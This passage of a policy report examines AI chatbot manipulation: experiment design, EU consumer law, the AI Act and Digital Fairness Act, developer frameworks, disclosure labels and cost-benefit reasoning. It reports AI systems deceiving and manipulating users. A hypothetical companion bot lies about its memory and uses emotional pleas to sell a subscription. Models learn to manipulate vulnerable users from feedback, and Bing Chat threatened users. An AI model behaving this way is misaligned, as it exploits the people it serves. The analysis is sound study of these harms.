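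With these results, a newspaper could truthfully report that the manipulative chatbot raised the share of bad purchases by 35, 25, 22 or 10 points. The 35-point figure compares it with an honest chatbot, as Sabour and colleagues did, and the 22-point figure compares it with a search page, as Salvi and colleagues did. Only the 10-point figure compares it with a human manipulator. If the human seller had also reached 55%, the study would still have shown serious harm, but no reason to think chatbots are worse than salesmen in the same conversation.

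The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. At a car dealership it replaces a salesman, and in an online shop it usually replaces a search page. A fraudster's chatbot may contact people no human would have had time to call, and then everything they lose is additional harm, even if the chatbot is no more persuasive than a person. An experiment with one conversation per participant can't show how many such people there are.

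The study would be affordable. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between the human seller and the chatbot, researchers would need about 390 people in each group, or roughly 2,000 in all, the size of the bookshop experiment. At ten minutes per customer, the human sellers would work for about 65 hours in total. The study would need somewhat more people because some sellers are better than others, and about four times as many to detect a 5-point gap. It should also include a chatbot slowed to human typing speed, since slowing the AI down removed its lead over champion debaters.

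### What ethics boards would allow

Akbulut and colleagues write that causing participants real harm is not defensible. They invented the funds, supplements and charities in their study, and told people afterwards that the investments had never taken place. Sabour and colleagues used imaginary decisions and excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition. Other studies were somewhat less restrictive. Salvi and colleagues recruited people who had agreed in advance to take part in studies involving deception, and Tang and colleagues let people withdraw after learning the truth and keep their pay.

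An ethics board would therefore probably approve the headphones study. The worst result for a participant is a week with the wrong headphones, and the free swap both measures that loss and repairs it. Unlike all of these studies, the Zurich researchers' experiment on Reddit lacked the first safeguard, participants' consent.

No ethics board should approve a study that steers people into real loans, or that gives people prone to psychosis a chatbot designed to agree with them. Because the permitted experiments also exclude vulnerable people, who may be most at risk, they may well understate the harm to this group.

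For such people, a study could remove a suspected harm instead of adding one. A companion-app company could recruit volunteers from its existing users and, for a random half, switch off the emotional farewells or reduce the flattery. The other half would keep the product they already had, so the study would make nobody worse off. After six months, researchers could compare the two groups' sleep, spending and contact with friends, and ask both groups whether they had used the app as much as they wanted to. This would test the second and third steps in real use. To test the fourth, researchers would also have to find out what the time on the app had replaced, because an hour with a chatbot may replace an hour with a friend or an hour of television.

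## Whether existing rules already cover AI manipulation

The argument's fourth claim is that general measures against manipulation don't address what is different about AI. Technology companies have an interest in denying this. Goutbeek (2025) reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth to tackle Big Tech* that when the European Commission consulted the public about new consumer rules, Apple, Google, TikTok and others replied that existing EU law already covers the harms. Whether they are right depends on what the law forbids and on what a regulator could find out and prove.

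### Rules for every manipulator

To convict someone of fraud, a prosecutor must usually prove that they dishonestly said something false for gain. Fraud law therefore covers a gang that talks people into fake investments, whether its members do this themselves or use a chatbot. It doesn't cover a guilt trip that contains no falsehood. It is also hard to apply when a chatbot has learned to lie without anybody knowing, since there is no dishonest person to convict.

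Consumer law is easier to break. The EU's main statute is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act*, combines a general ban on unfair practices with rules on misleading claims and omissions, restrictions on aggressive selling, and a list of practices that are always illegal. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead anyone. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain that the practice only has to be likely to affect an average consumer's decision. Even accurate information can be misleading if the trader presents it in a way that distorts the choice, so a shop's chatbot could break the law by overwhelming customers with true but one-sided facts.

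In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their choice, even if the seller didn't intend to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, small losses to many people can count as substantial injury, but emotional harm doesn't ordinarily make a practice unfair.

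Some of these rules assume a human seller. The EU's list of banned practices includes explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger unless they buy. A companion chatbot that says it will be deleted unless the user subscribes makes much the same appeal, but not about a job or livelihood. A regulator could still use the general ban, but it would have to argue that the plea was unfair instead of pointing to the list.

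### The AI Act's ban, element by element

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned certain AI systems that manipulate or deceive people (Article 5(1)(a)) or exploit vulnerable people (Article 5(1)(b)). The European Commission's guidelines are the most detailed interpretation available, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under the guidelines, a system violates Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets four conditions.

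The easiest condition to meet is that somebody markets the system, puts it into service or uses it. Both the company that supplies the system and an organisation that uses it can be liable.

The system must also use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The European Commission doesn't read "purposefully" as requiring intention. Citing Carroll and colleagues, it includes systems that learned to manipulate from their training data, or because manipulation got them better human feedback. The ban can also apply when people know about the influence but can't resist it, so an open guilt trip can count. Incidental manipulation is exempt if the supplier took appropriate steps to prevent serious harm.

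Next, the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and leads them to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Commission borrows the idea from consumer law and would normally consider an average member of the group the system affects. Where the manipulation is highly personalised, an authority may consider the particular person instead, which makes the test more suitable for a chatbot that says something different to each user.

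The last condition is that the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and it can fall on someone other than the person manipulated. Whether it is significant depends partly on how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But under the guidelines, the effects on individuals must also be "material and significant in each case".

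Article 5(1)(b) requires the same distortion and significant harm. The system must also exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty, but it need not have impaired an informed decision. The Commission writes that loneliness is not such a situation, because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it might still break Article 5(1)(a).

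Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly. It treats the bans as an addition to consumer law, and the same conduct can break both. The AI Act applies beyond buying and selling and recognises more kinds of harm than consumer law, but consumer law can apply even when the harm is not significant.

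### A lonely subscriber

In a hypothetical case, Luc, a widower in Ghent, talks to a companion app every evening. One night he mentions that he may stop. The chatbot replies that their evenings mean a great deal to it, and that it will forget everything he has told it about his wife unless he takes the premium plan. The free plan actually remembers just as much, but Luc subscribes for €50 a month. Nobody at the company wrote that reply, but the company had trained the chatbot on conversations that led to subscriptions.

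Under EU consumer law, the claim about memory is a straightforward case because it is a false statement about the product, likely to affect an average customer's decision, and the company's ignorance is no defence. The case would be harder if the chatbot had said only that it would miss Luc. A regulator would then have to argue that this was aggressive selling, and might want to show that Luc was especially vulnerable. The directive recognises vulnerability due to infirmity, age or credulity, none of which obviously applies to a lonely man of sixty.

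Under the AI Act, the company can't rely on its lack of intent either, and the chatbot plausibly impaired Luc's decision. The case will probably fail on the requirement of significant harm. A loss of €600 matters to many people, but Luc can cancel. His case falls between two of the Commission's examples. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, with a risk of suicide, causes significant psychological harm. An app that is merely designed to seem human, and so keeps people more engaged, is likely to be legal.

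| What the chatbot does | EU consumer law | AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about its memory and sells a €600 subscription | Illegal | Probably legal, because the harm is too small |
| Sells the same subscription by saying it would miss him | Uncertain | Probably legal, for the same reason |
| Gets him to spend his life savings on premium features | Illegal if it lied, otherwise uncertain | Probably illegal |
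| Sells nothing, but talks him out of taking his heart medicine | Probably doesn't apply | Probably illegal if the company took no precautions |

These verdicts are estimates, and a court might disagree with any of them. They suggest that when a chatbot is selling something, the AI-specific ban adds little to ordinary consumer law beyond a larger fine in the worst cases. The ban adds the most outside commerce, where a consumer regulator may have no power to act.

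The AI Act also does little about scale. If 100,000 people subscribe for the same reason as Luc, together they lose €60 million a year. Authorities may consider the number of victims, but the harm to each person must still be significant, so a company that takes a modest amount from everyone may avoid the ban. American policy treats small losses to many people as substantial injury, so it is better suited to manipulation by a machine that can hold a million conversations.

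In Rathenau Instituut's *AI and manipulation*, policy analyst Tjerk Timan criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for a related reason. He argues that people can't easily prove psychological damage from a hidden algorithm, and that most such harm builds up slowly while the law deals with single instances. The final text partly addresses this by including financial harm and harm that hasn't happened yet, and the guidelines allow for cumulative effects. But someone would still have to measure how a year of evenings affected Luc.

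### Intention, responsibility and private conversations

The responsibility gap, in which a machine does wrong and no person is to blame, looks smaller in law than in philosophy. Neither consumer law nor Article 5 requires guilty intent. Luc's subscription contract is with the company that runs the app, so the company has to answer to him even if a supplier's model produced the lie. It may then dispute the matter with the supplier, but Luc doesn't have to work out which of them was at fault. A gap remains when no company is within easy reach of European authorities, as when a fraudster abroad runs a freely downloadable model, but the same gap exists for fraudsters abroad who don't use AI.

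The larger difficulty is that only Luc and the company see the conversation. Luc believes the chatbot, so he has no reason to complain, and his neighbour may have received a different reply. A consumer inspector posing as a customer would probably not resemble the lonely people the tactic works on. If the chatbot had learned to manipulate only vulnerable users, as Williams and Carroll's models did, most test conversations would look harmless.

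Authorities have ways to get information from companies. The FTC can order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of wrongdoing, and in September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office gained powers on 2 August 2026 to investigate general-purpose models and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests concerned safety, security and training data. The AI Office also supervises chatbots built by the company that made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others. A national authority would probably supervise Luc's app, because it is built on someone else's model.

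So the general rules already forbid much AI manipulation, at least in commerce, but they rely on somebody noticing it, which is less likely when the manipulator is a personalised chatbot. This supports the fourth claim, but the remedy is routine access to records and tests with realistic vulnerable users, neither of which requires a new definition of manipulation.

### What the newer laws would add

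On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the 2005 directive. Michael McGrath, the consumer protection commissioner, said that people "deserve the same high level of protection" online and in shops (Cyprus Mail, *EU to ban misleading online sales tactics and subscription traps*, 2026). So the Commission is mostly trying to fix the general law.

Some of the changes would help Luc. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the new text would extend the definition of vulnerability to people whose judgment is impaired by a grave misfortune or circumstance. That would plausibly cover recent bereavement, but perhaps not ordinary loneliness. The text would also bar companies from designing or running online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. A sentence in a chat may not count as part of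 an "interface", but the general rules on misleading claims would cover it anyway.

Other clauses deal with chatbots more directly. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), makers of products that foreseeably encourage compulsive use would have to let consumers switch off certain features, including those that simulate a relationship, such as repeated prompts to keep talking. The explanatory text mentions AI companions, and the authorities that enforce the AI Act would also enforce this rule. Courts and regulators could order companies to disclose how an online practice works, subject to protection for trade secrets. A trader held liable could recover money from partners who contributed to the breach, including software suppliers. An AI agent that shops for a consumer would have to disclose any payment it gets for proposing a purchase and ask for confirmation,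 even if the consumer had told it to buy without asking.

The disclosure power comes closest to solving the problem of private conversations, but a regulator would still need some reason to ask. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog also notes that the Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal bans only advertising that targets known minors or uses sensitive data such as health records. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough where AI agents are involved. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to agree on a text, which would apply a year after it entered into force, so it is unlikely to help anyone like Luc before 2028.

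American states have passed narrower laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and to remind users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires a procedure for suicidal users. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must give extra reminders to users they know are minors. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier draft also restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people using the app, but legislators removed this before passing the law.

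These laws would do little about the lie that persuaded Luc, because he knows he is talking to a machine and he isn't suicidal. The laws apply to harms that general consumer law handles badly, especially emotional harm and harm to children. Luc's subscription still falls under the older rules.

### How developers have split

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both published frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm at scale. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and Akbulut and colleagues have since published some of the experiments.

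Five months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had done the opposite and dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, which had originally tracked it alongside risks such as cyberattacks. It said persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria for tracking a risk. The risk must be plausible, measurable and severe, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to undo. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

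The companies disagree less than these decisions suggest. Both limit their frameworks to severe harm, but they differ over whether manipulation can cause it. The evidence on attitudes gives OpenAI's position some support. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the persuasive effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. Political chatbots also seem to reach only a small share of people. But manipulation could still cause severe harm by affecting a single irreversible event, such as a close election, or by influencing a few people with unusual power. Neither framework would have protected Luc, because €600 is far below both thresholds.

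The split also matters less in Europe than it used to. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address harmful manipulation, along with risks such as biological weapons and loss of control. Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI have both signed the EU's voluntary code for showing compliance. OpenAI can leave persuasion out of its own framework, but it still has obligations to the AI Office on manipulation.

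### Labels and warnings

Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves as automated. Experiments suggest that disclosure does little to reduce persuasion. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes one in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a policy. The argument was labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or left unlabeled. The arguments shifted participants' views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although 92% of participants believed them. The data are from 2024, and the experiment tested single messages rather than conversations.

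In the week before the EU rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for it. A third of the participants saw no label, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. Another third saw a prominent "AI-generated" card and a banner that stayed on screen, and their support rose by 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out any effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction. The label seems to have made little difference because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI.

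The remaining participants saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions. These set out the position it would argue for, the method it would use, and the requirement that it conceal its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much. They argued back more, rated the conversation as more manipulative, and thought worse of the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't say which part of the disclosure caused the difference. Learning that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose would make most people wary, and an honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose.

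Even a vague warning can help people resist persuasion by AI. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before the conversation, some participants read a short notice that language models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively. Warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes by about 48%, or roughly 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. The warnings didn't significantly lower people's general trust in AI.

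The evidence is less encouraging for someone like Luc. These experiments all concerned political opinions, whereas in the bookshop experiment, a "Sponsored" label combined with an advance warning barely reduced the share of people who chose sponsored books. Shoppers, unlike people defending a political opinion, may see little reason to resist a recommendation for something they half want. People may also stop noticing a disclosure they see every evening, and a company that wants to deceive its customers can write a misleading one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr conclude that disclosures of intent should be binding and open to audit.

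Nobody in these experiments faced a human persuader, so the results don't show whether the remedies work better against AI. There is good reason to expect them to work against people too, because both teams took the idea from persuasion-knowledge theory, which researchers developed in the 1990s to explain how consumers deal with advertisers and salespeople. The theory holds that people resist more once they recognise an attempt to persuade them. The EU already requires political advertisements to name their sponsors. If a warning halves persuasion by people as well as by chatbots, it is a general measure rather than one specific to AI.

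Even so, a warning might help more against chatbots than against human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues found that elite debaters moved people by 8.3 points and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. If a warning halved both effects, it would remove about 6.5 points of the AI's influence and about 4 of the debaters', and the AI's lead would shrink to 2.3 points. A warning also does less when the persuader's purpose is already obvious, as with a car salesman, whereas people often consult a chatbot as if it were neutral.

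Disclosure also has a practical advantage with chatbots. A regulator can require a company to display its chatbot's instructions word for word in every conversation, and can check the display against the company's records. A sales manager's instructions to staff may never be written down, and a salesman can read out a warning in a tone that makes it sound like a joke. Disclosure may therefore suit chatbots better even if people respond to it the same way with human and AI persuaders. Researchers could test whether they do by randomly assigning people to a human or an AI persuader, with or without the same disclosure of its aims, and comparing how much the disclosure reduces each one's effect. Disclosure wouldn't help with a chatbot that learned to manipulate from its training, because its instructions might contain nothing to disclose.

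## Who must prove what, and how much priority follows

Suppose two officials agree about what every experiment on AI manipulation found. One wants to wait because nobody has shown that people in ordinary life lose more to chatbots than they would to salesmen. The other points out that the companies hold the conversations that could show whether they do, and wants to act now. They disagree about who has to produce the missing evidence, so rereading the experiments won't settle their disagreement. The dispute over the argument's fifth claim, that separate attention would do enough good to be worthwhile, is also partly about who has to produce the evidence.

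### Marginal harm first

The sceptical official thinks that anyone who wants special measures must first show *marginal harm*, meaning harm that would not have happened without AI. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out how to show this for criminal misuse of models that anyone can download. They ask an analyst to name the threat and the people behind it, describe how much of that harm already occurs and what defences exist, give evidence of additional risk, consider how easily society could defend against it, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

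For the imaginary gang that runs investment fraud by chatbot, the additional harm is the harm to people too poor to be worth a human fraudster's time. Its size depends on how many strangers will talk to the chatbot and how easily telephone companies and banks could obstruct the fraud. An analyst needs to identify this additional harm to know which facts to check, because observing that chatbots are persuasive is not enough.

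Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They add that these six studies may still be right, but aren't enough on their own to show added risk. Their approach can also support action. They judged that downloadable models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts do what once took skill with Photoshop. They judged the marginal risk from models that search software for weaknesses to be low, but that judgment is now outdated because models have become far better at hacking. A finding of low marginal risk should therefore probably hold only for a limited time.

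The best reason for starting with marginal harm is that a measure can't prevent harm that would happen anyway. Banning a dealer's chatbot does little for car buyers if the dealer then hires salesmen who use the same lines. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies a similar test to companies' safety frameworks, which it considers especially valuable for risks where a model is "not merely a similarly effective alternative to existing tools."

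The test is harder to apply to manipulation that nobody ordered. Kapoor and colleagues ask who the malicious actors are, but nobody malicious was behind the companion app that learned to tell Luc it would forget his wife. An analyst could name the training method instead, but would find it harder to say how much of that harm existed before.

The result also depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, lists several, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop's first assistant talks 10 customers in 1,000 into a worse purchase, and that each new version adds one more. No version looks much worse than the last, but after 20 updates the figure is 30 in 1,000. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk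 Reporting* reports that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises undetected. Human salespeople are a steadier baseline for manipulation, at least until they start using lines written by chatbots.

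According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. If governments waited for proof of marginal harm before doing anything, including funding research, they might wait a long time.

### Delay and alarm

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that industries have used this kind of waiting to protect themselves. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Opponents of action on climate change later said much the same. Casper and colleagues see a risk that calls for evidence about AI will work the same way. They complain that one prominent call did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors, though a later version of the call noted that several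 authors had unlisted ones.

They also argue that the available evidence is a biased sample. Researchers study what they can measure, and companies choose what to publish. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. Manipulation research is exposed to the same bias, because counting guilt trips in transcripts is much easier than following lonely people for years.

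A sceptic can answer that honest scientists ask for more evidence too, so the tobacco industry's use of the request doesn't discredit it. The historical examples are also all dangers that turned out to be real. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing messages too brief to notice had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola at a cinema. The claim alarmed the public, and Britain and Australia later banned subliminal advertising. Vicary eventually admitted that he had too little data to mean anything. Those bans did little harm, but alarm can also help the people it is directed against, as when critics of Cambridge Analytica repeated the company's boasts about its power over voters. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024), the call that Casper and colleagues criticise, warns that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks may do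 more harm than good.

### Harm that is hard to see or undo

People who favour precaution point to cases such as asbestos, where scientists proved the link with lung disease too late to prevent severe damage. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes weaker and stronger versions. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The 1998 Wingspread conference statement goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

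Precaution is especially appealing here because evidence of manipulation would be scarce even if the harm were great. Someone who has been fooled has no reason to complain, and ethics boards rightly forbid the most informative experiments. Akbulut and colleagues add that harm too slight to matter to any one person may still amount to large-scale harm across a society.

The companies also know more about their products than anyone else. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for shifting the burden of proof to AI developers, partly by analogy with a dispute over French nuclear tests. In a 1995 dissent at the International Court of Justice, Judge Weeramantry reasoned that the party causing a danger may hold most of the information about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that a company has a reason to study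 its product if it must show the product is safe, but may prefer not to know if the product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. Arcuri proposes sharing the burden. Critics would have to give some evidence of serious harm, and the company would then have to supply information about its product. That seems fair to a company like the one behind Luc's app, which would have to share its records but wouldn't have to prove the absence of harm.

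Harm that nobody can undo strengthens the case. If one option is irreversible and we expect to learn more later, keeping the other options open has value, as with a rainforest that nobody could restore after logging. Most of the manipulation studied so far can be undone. Luc can cancel his subscription, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days. But nobody can recall a downloadable model after its release, so precaution gives a stronger reason to test such models beforehand. Some individual losses are also permanent, such as a suicide or savings sent to a fraudster abroad.

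Precaution is a poor guide to how far a measure should go. One precise version of it is *maximin*, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In an example from the encyclopedia, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is better than 5, even if the 15 is almost certain. A government that followed this rule might ban health chatbots because in rare cases they cause delusions, however many patients they helped.

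A ban on health chatbots could also have terrible outcomes, since a chatbot might have persuaded someone to accept cancer treatment they would otherwise have refused. The philosopher Daniel Steel deals with this problem by ruling out any precaution that the precautionary principle would also advise against. A ban probably fails that requirement, while a duty to test the chatbots before release probably meets it.

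### A burden that rises with the measure

A third position is that the evidence needed depends on the proposed action. *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* asks for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". The economist Alan Randall, whose view is also in the encyclopedia, argues that stronger remedies need stronger evidence or a worse threat. He accepts a lower standard for remedies that are likely to produce evidence themselves.

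Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive, while requiring a nutrition label is process. They accept that a limited understanding of the risks can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. So they are closer to the people they criticise than the quarrel over tobacco suggests, and the two sides disagree mainly about how much a government should require while it is still learning.

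They list 15 evidence-seeking measures, including independent risk assessments, incident reports, monitoring after release and whistleblower protection. They think the downside of such rules is often small, such as some unnecessary paperwork. Manipulation is a harder case because much of the evidence is private conversations. Luc might dislike an inspector reading what he said about his wife as much as he dislikes the sales line. Having language models do the reading, as Anthropic did, protects users better, but outsiders then have to trust the company's account.

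A measure's legal form can also be a bad guide to how restrictive it is. A process rule that put a frightening warning on every health chatbot might keep more people from good advice than a narrow ban on hidden sales commissions. The burden of proof should rise with what people actually lose. With that correction, this position seems the most defensible of the three, because it explains why the sceptical official can be right about a ban but wrong about a study.

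### What separate attention costs

The most easily underrated drawback of restricting manipulation is the loss of useful persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* predicts that limits on manipulation will also affect beneficial uses. In an experiment it cites, with 2,190 people, a short conversation with GPT-4 lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect was still there two months later. Rules against changing deeply held beliefs would stop such conversations too. Rules against particular tactics have the same problem. For example, a ban on appealing to guilt would stop a chatbot from reminding a smoker how much his daughter wants him at her wedding, though he may be grateful for the reminder.

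Training models not to manipulate has similar difficulties, according to the same survey. Developers who reward truthfulness have to decide what is true, and they can end up rewarding subtler deception. If they train for users' well-being instead, they have to choose between what users want in the moment and what users would want on reflection.

Limits on political persuasion would also limit speech. In the experiments, political chatbots mostly gave facts and arguments, so a rule against persuasive chatbots would mainly suppress facts and arguments. It would also let officials decide which arguments count as manipulative, and a government could use that power against its opponents. The legal position in the United States is debated. *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) covers both a right not to be manipulated and whether AIs should have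 First Amendment protection.

Repeated warnings might make people distrust accurate chatbot answers, including medical ones, but there is little evidence for this. The single notice that Orchinik and Rand tested didn't significantly lower general trust in AI, and nobody has tested the effect of years of warnings.

Attention is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is AI-generated. Detection software misses some AI-generated content, but a team that looked only for such content would probably still ignore most misleading posts. AI companies face a similar choice, because staff who run persuasion experiments can't spend that time testing for cyberattack or biological weapons risks.

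Research is partly an exception, because what it finds about machines often applies to people. An AI persuader can deliver the same pitch a thousand times with only one thing changed, which no salesman can do. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed their AI down and learned something about the value of speed and length that could also help explain human persuasion.

### A break-even calculation

These considerations fit into a simple formula. A measure is worth taking when

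*p* × *H* × *s* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the marginal harm is real, *H* is its size if it is, *s* is the share of it that the measure would prevent, and *C* is the cost, including any useful persuasion lost.

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the evidence makes it 30% likely that the worry about AI manipulation is justified, and that, if it is, AI manipulation causes £200 million a year of marginal harm in some country. The ban covers every chatbot that tries to change people's choices.

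| Measure | Cost a year | Share of harm prevented | Expected benefit a year | Probability needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme | £1 million | 5% | £3 million | 10% |
| Disclosure duty | £10 million | 20% | £12 million | 25% |
| Ban | £120 million | 80% | £48 million | 75% |

On the same evidence, the research programme passes easily, the disclosure duty passes narrowly, and the ban fails by a wide margin, even though it would prevent the most harm. Someone who thought the harm only 20% likely would drop the disclosure duty and keep the research. The ban would pass only if the harm were at least 75% likely, and the existing evidence doesn't come close to showing that for a whole country.

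The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some reason to put the probability well below certainty. It found limited systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread in the real world, or more effective there than human-written content. It also reported gaps in knowledge about how AI manipulation works, whether AI is equally good at creating true and false beliefs, and how long-term relationships with chatbots affect people. Newer experiments have narrowed some of these gaps. The survey reported only that AI often matched or beat non-experts in conversation, and AI has since beaten champion debaters. But Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial found only a tiny effect from covert political persuasion, so not all the newer evidence raises the probability.

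The 5% for research is also too low, because research is useful mainly for changing later decisions. Suppose a perfect study could show whether the harm is real. If the harm is real, the government would adopt the ban, which would prevent £160 million of harm a year for £120 million, a gain of £40 million. If not, it would do nothing. Since the harm is 30% likely, the average gain is £12 million a year. Without the study, the better of the other two measures is the disclosure duty, with an average gain of £2 million a year. The study would therefore be worth up to £10 million a year. Real studies are imperfect, but they can be cheap. The headphones experiment with 2,000 people would need £80,000 worth of headphones, plus wages and the researchers' time.

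A careless analyst would overstate the harm by counting losses that a ban can't prevent. Suppose chatbots are involved in £600 million of losses a year, but salesmen and human fraudsters would have caused two thirds of them anyway. An analyst who put the whole £600 million into the formula, instead of the £200 million that chatbots added, would get £144 million for the ban and approve it.

People who object to manipulation itself will want to include process harm. If hidden steering happens 100 million times a year and each instance counts as a wrong worth £1, that adds £100 million of practically certain harm. The ban would then prevent £128 million of harm and just pass. Whether £1 is the right value for being steered towards a sponsored novel is a question of values that no experiment can answer. The extra £100 million also counts only if human sellers would not have done the steering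 instead.

A narrower ban, covering only concealed sales goals, can do better than either side might expect. If it cost £15 million and prevented 40% of the harm, its expected benefit would be £24 million. Companies would lose little useful persuasion, since an honest adviser rarely needs to hide whom it works for.

Under the formula, a 1% chance of £6 billion in harm counts the same as a 30% chance of £200 million, because the expected harm is £60 million in both cases. Defenders of precaution would object, especially if the £6 billion in harm could not be undone. They have a point about permanently losing options, but tiny probabilities are easy to invent, and almost any restriction can be justified by imagining a large enough disaster. To guard against this, Randall requires credible scientific evidence that the threat is plausible before relaxing the usual standards.

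### Preparing for stronger systems

Some advocates accept that the harm is small today but argue from the trend, since earlier chatbots only matched ordinary people and current ones beat champion debaters. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts prediction, modelling and simulation as evidence, alongside harm already observed. That is reasonable, because visible warning signs can justify acting before serious harm occurs.

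But AI's growing persuasive skill does not yet show that harm is growing. Few people answer campaign texts, so a chatbot twice as persuasive would raise the estimated shift across the whole audience only from 0.06 points to 0.12. Persuasive skill may also level off in typed chat, because the AI's lead seems to come from writing more and faster than people do, and readers can take in only so much.

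Use and reliance matter more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, up from 200 million a year before. It says that systems could gain influence if people become more attached to them, and that AI agents could go beyond talking, for instance by ordering presents for a target or blackmailing them. It also says that practical obstacles could cause the risks to level off. A forecast of harm should therefore track how many people consult chatbots about decisions, and how often they follow the advice without checking it. Defences may also improve, since a buyer's AI assistant could check the claims made by the dealer's.

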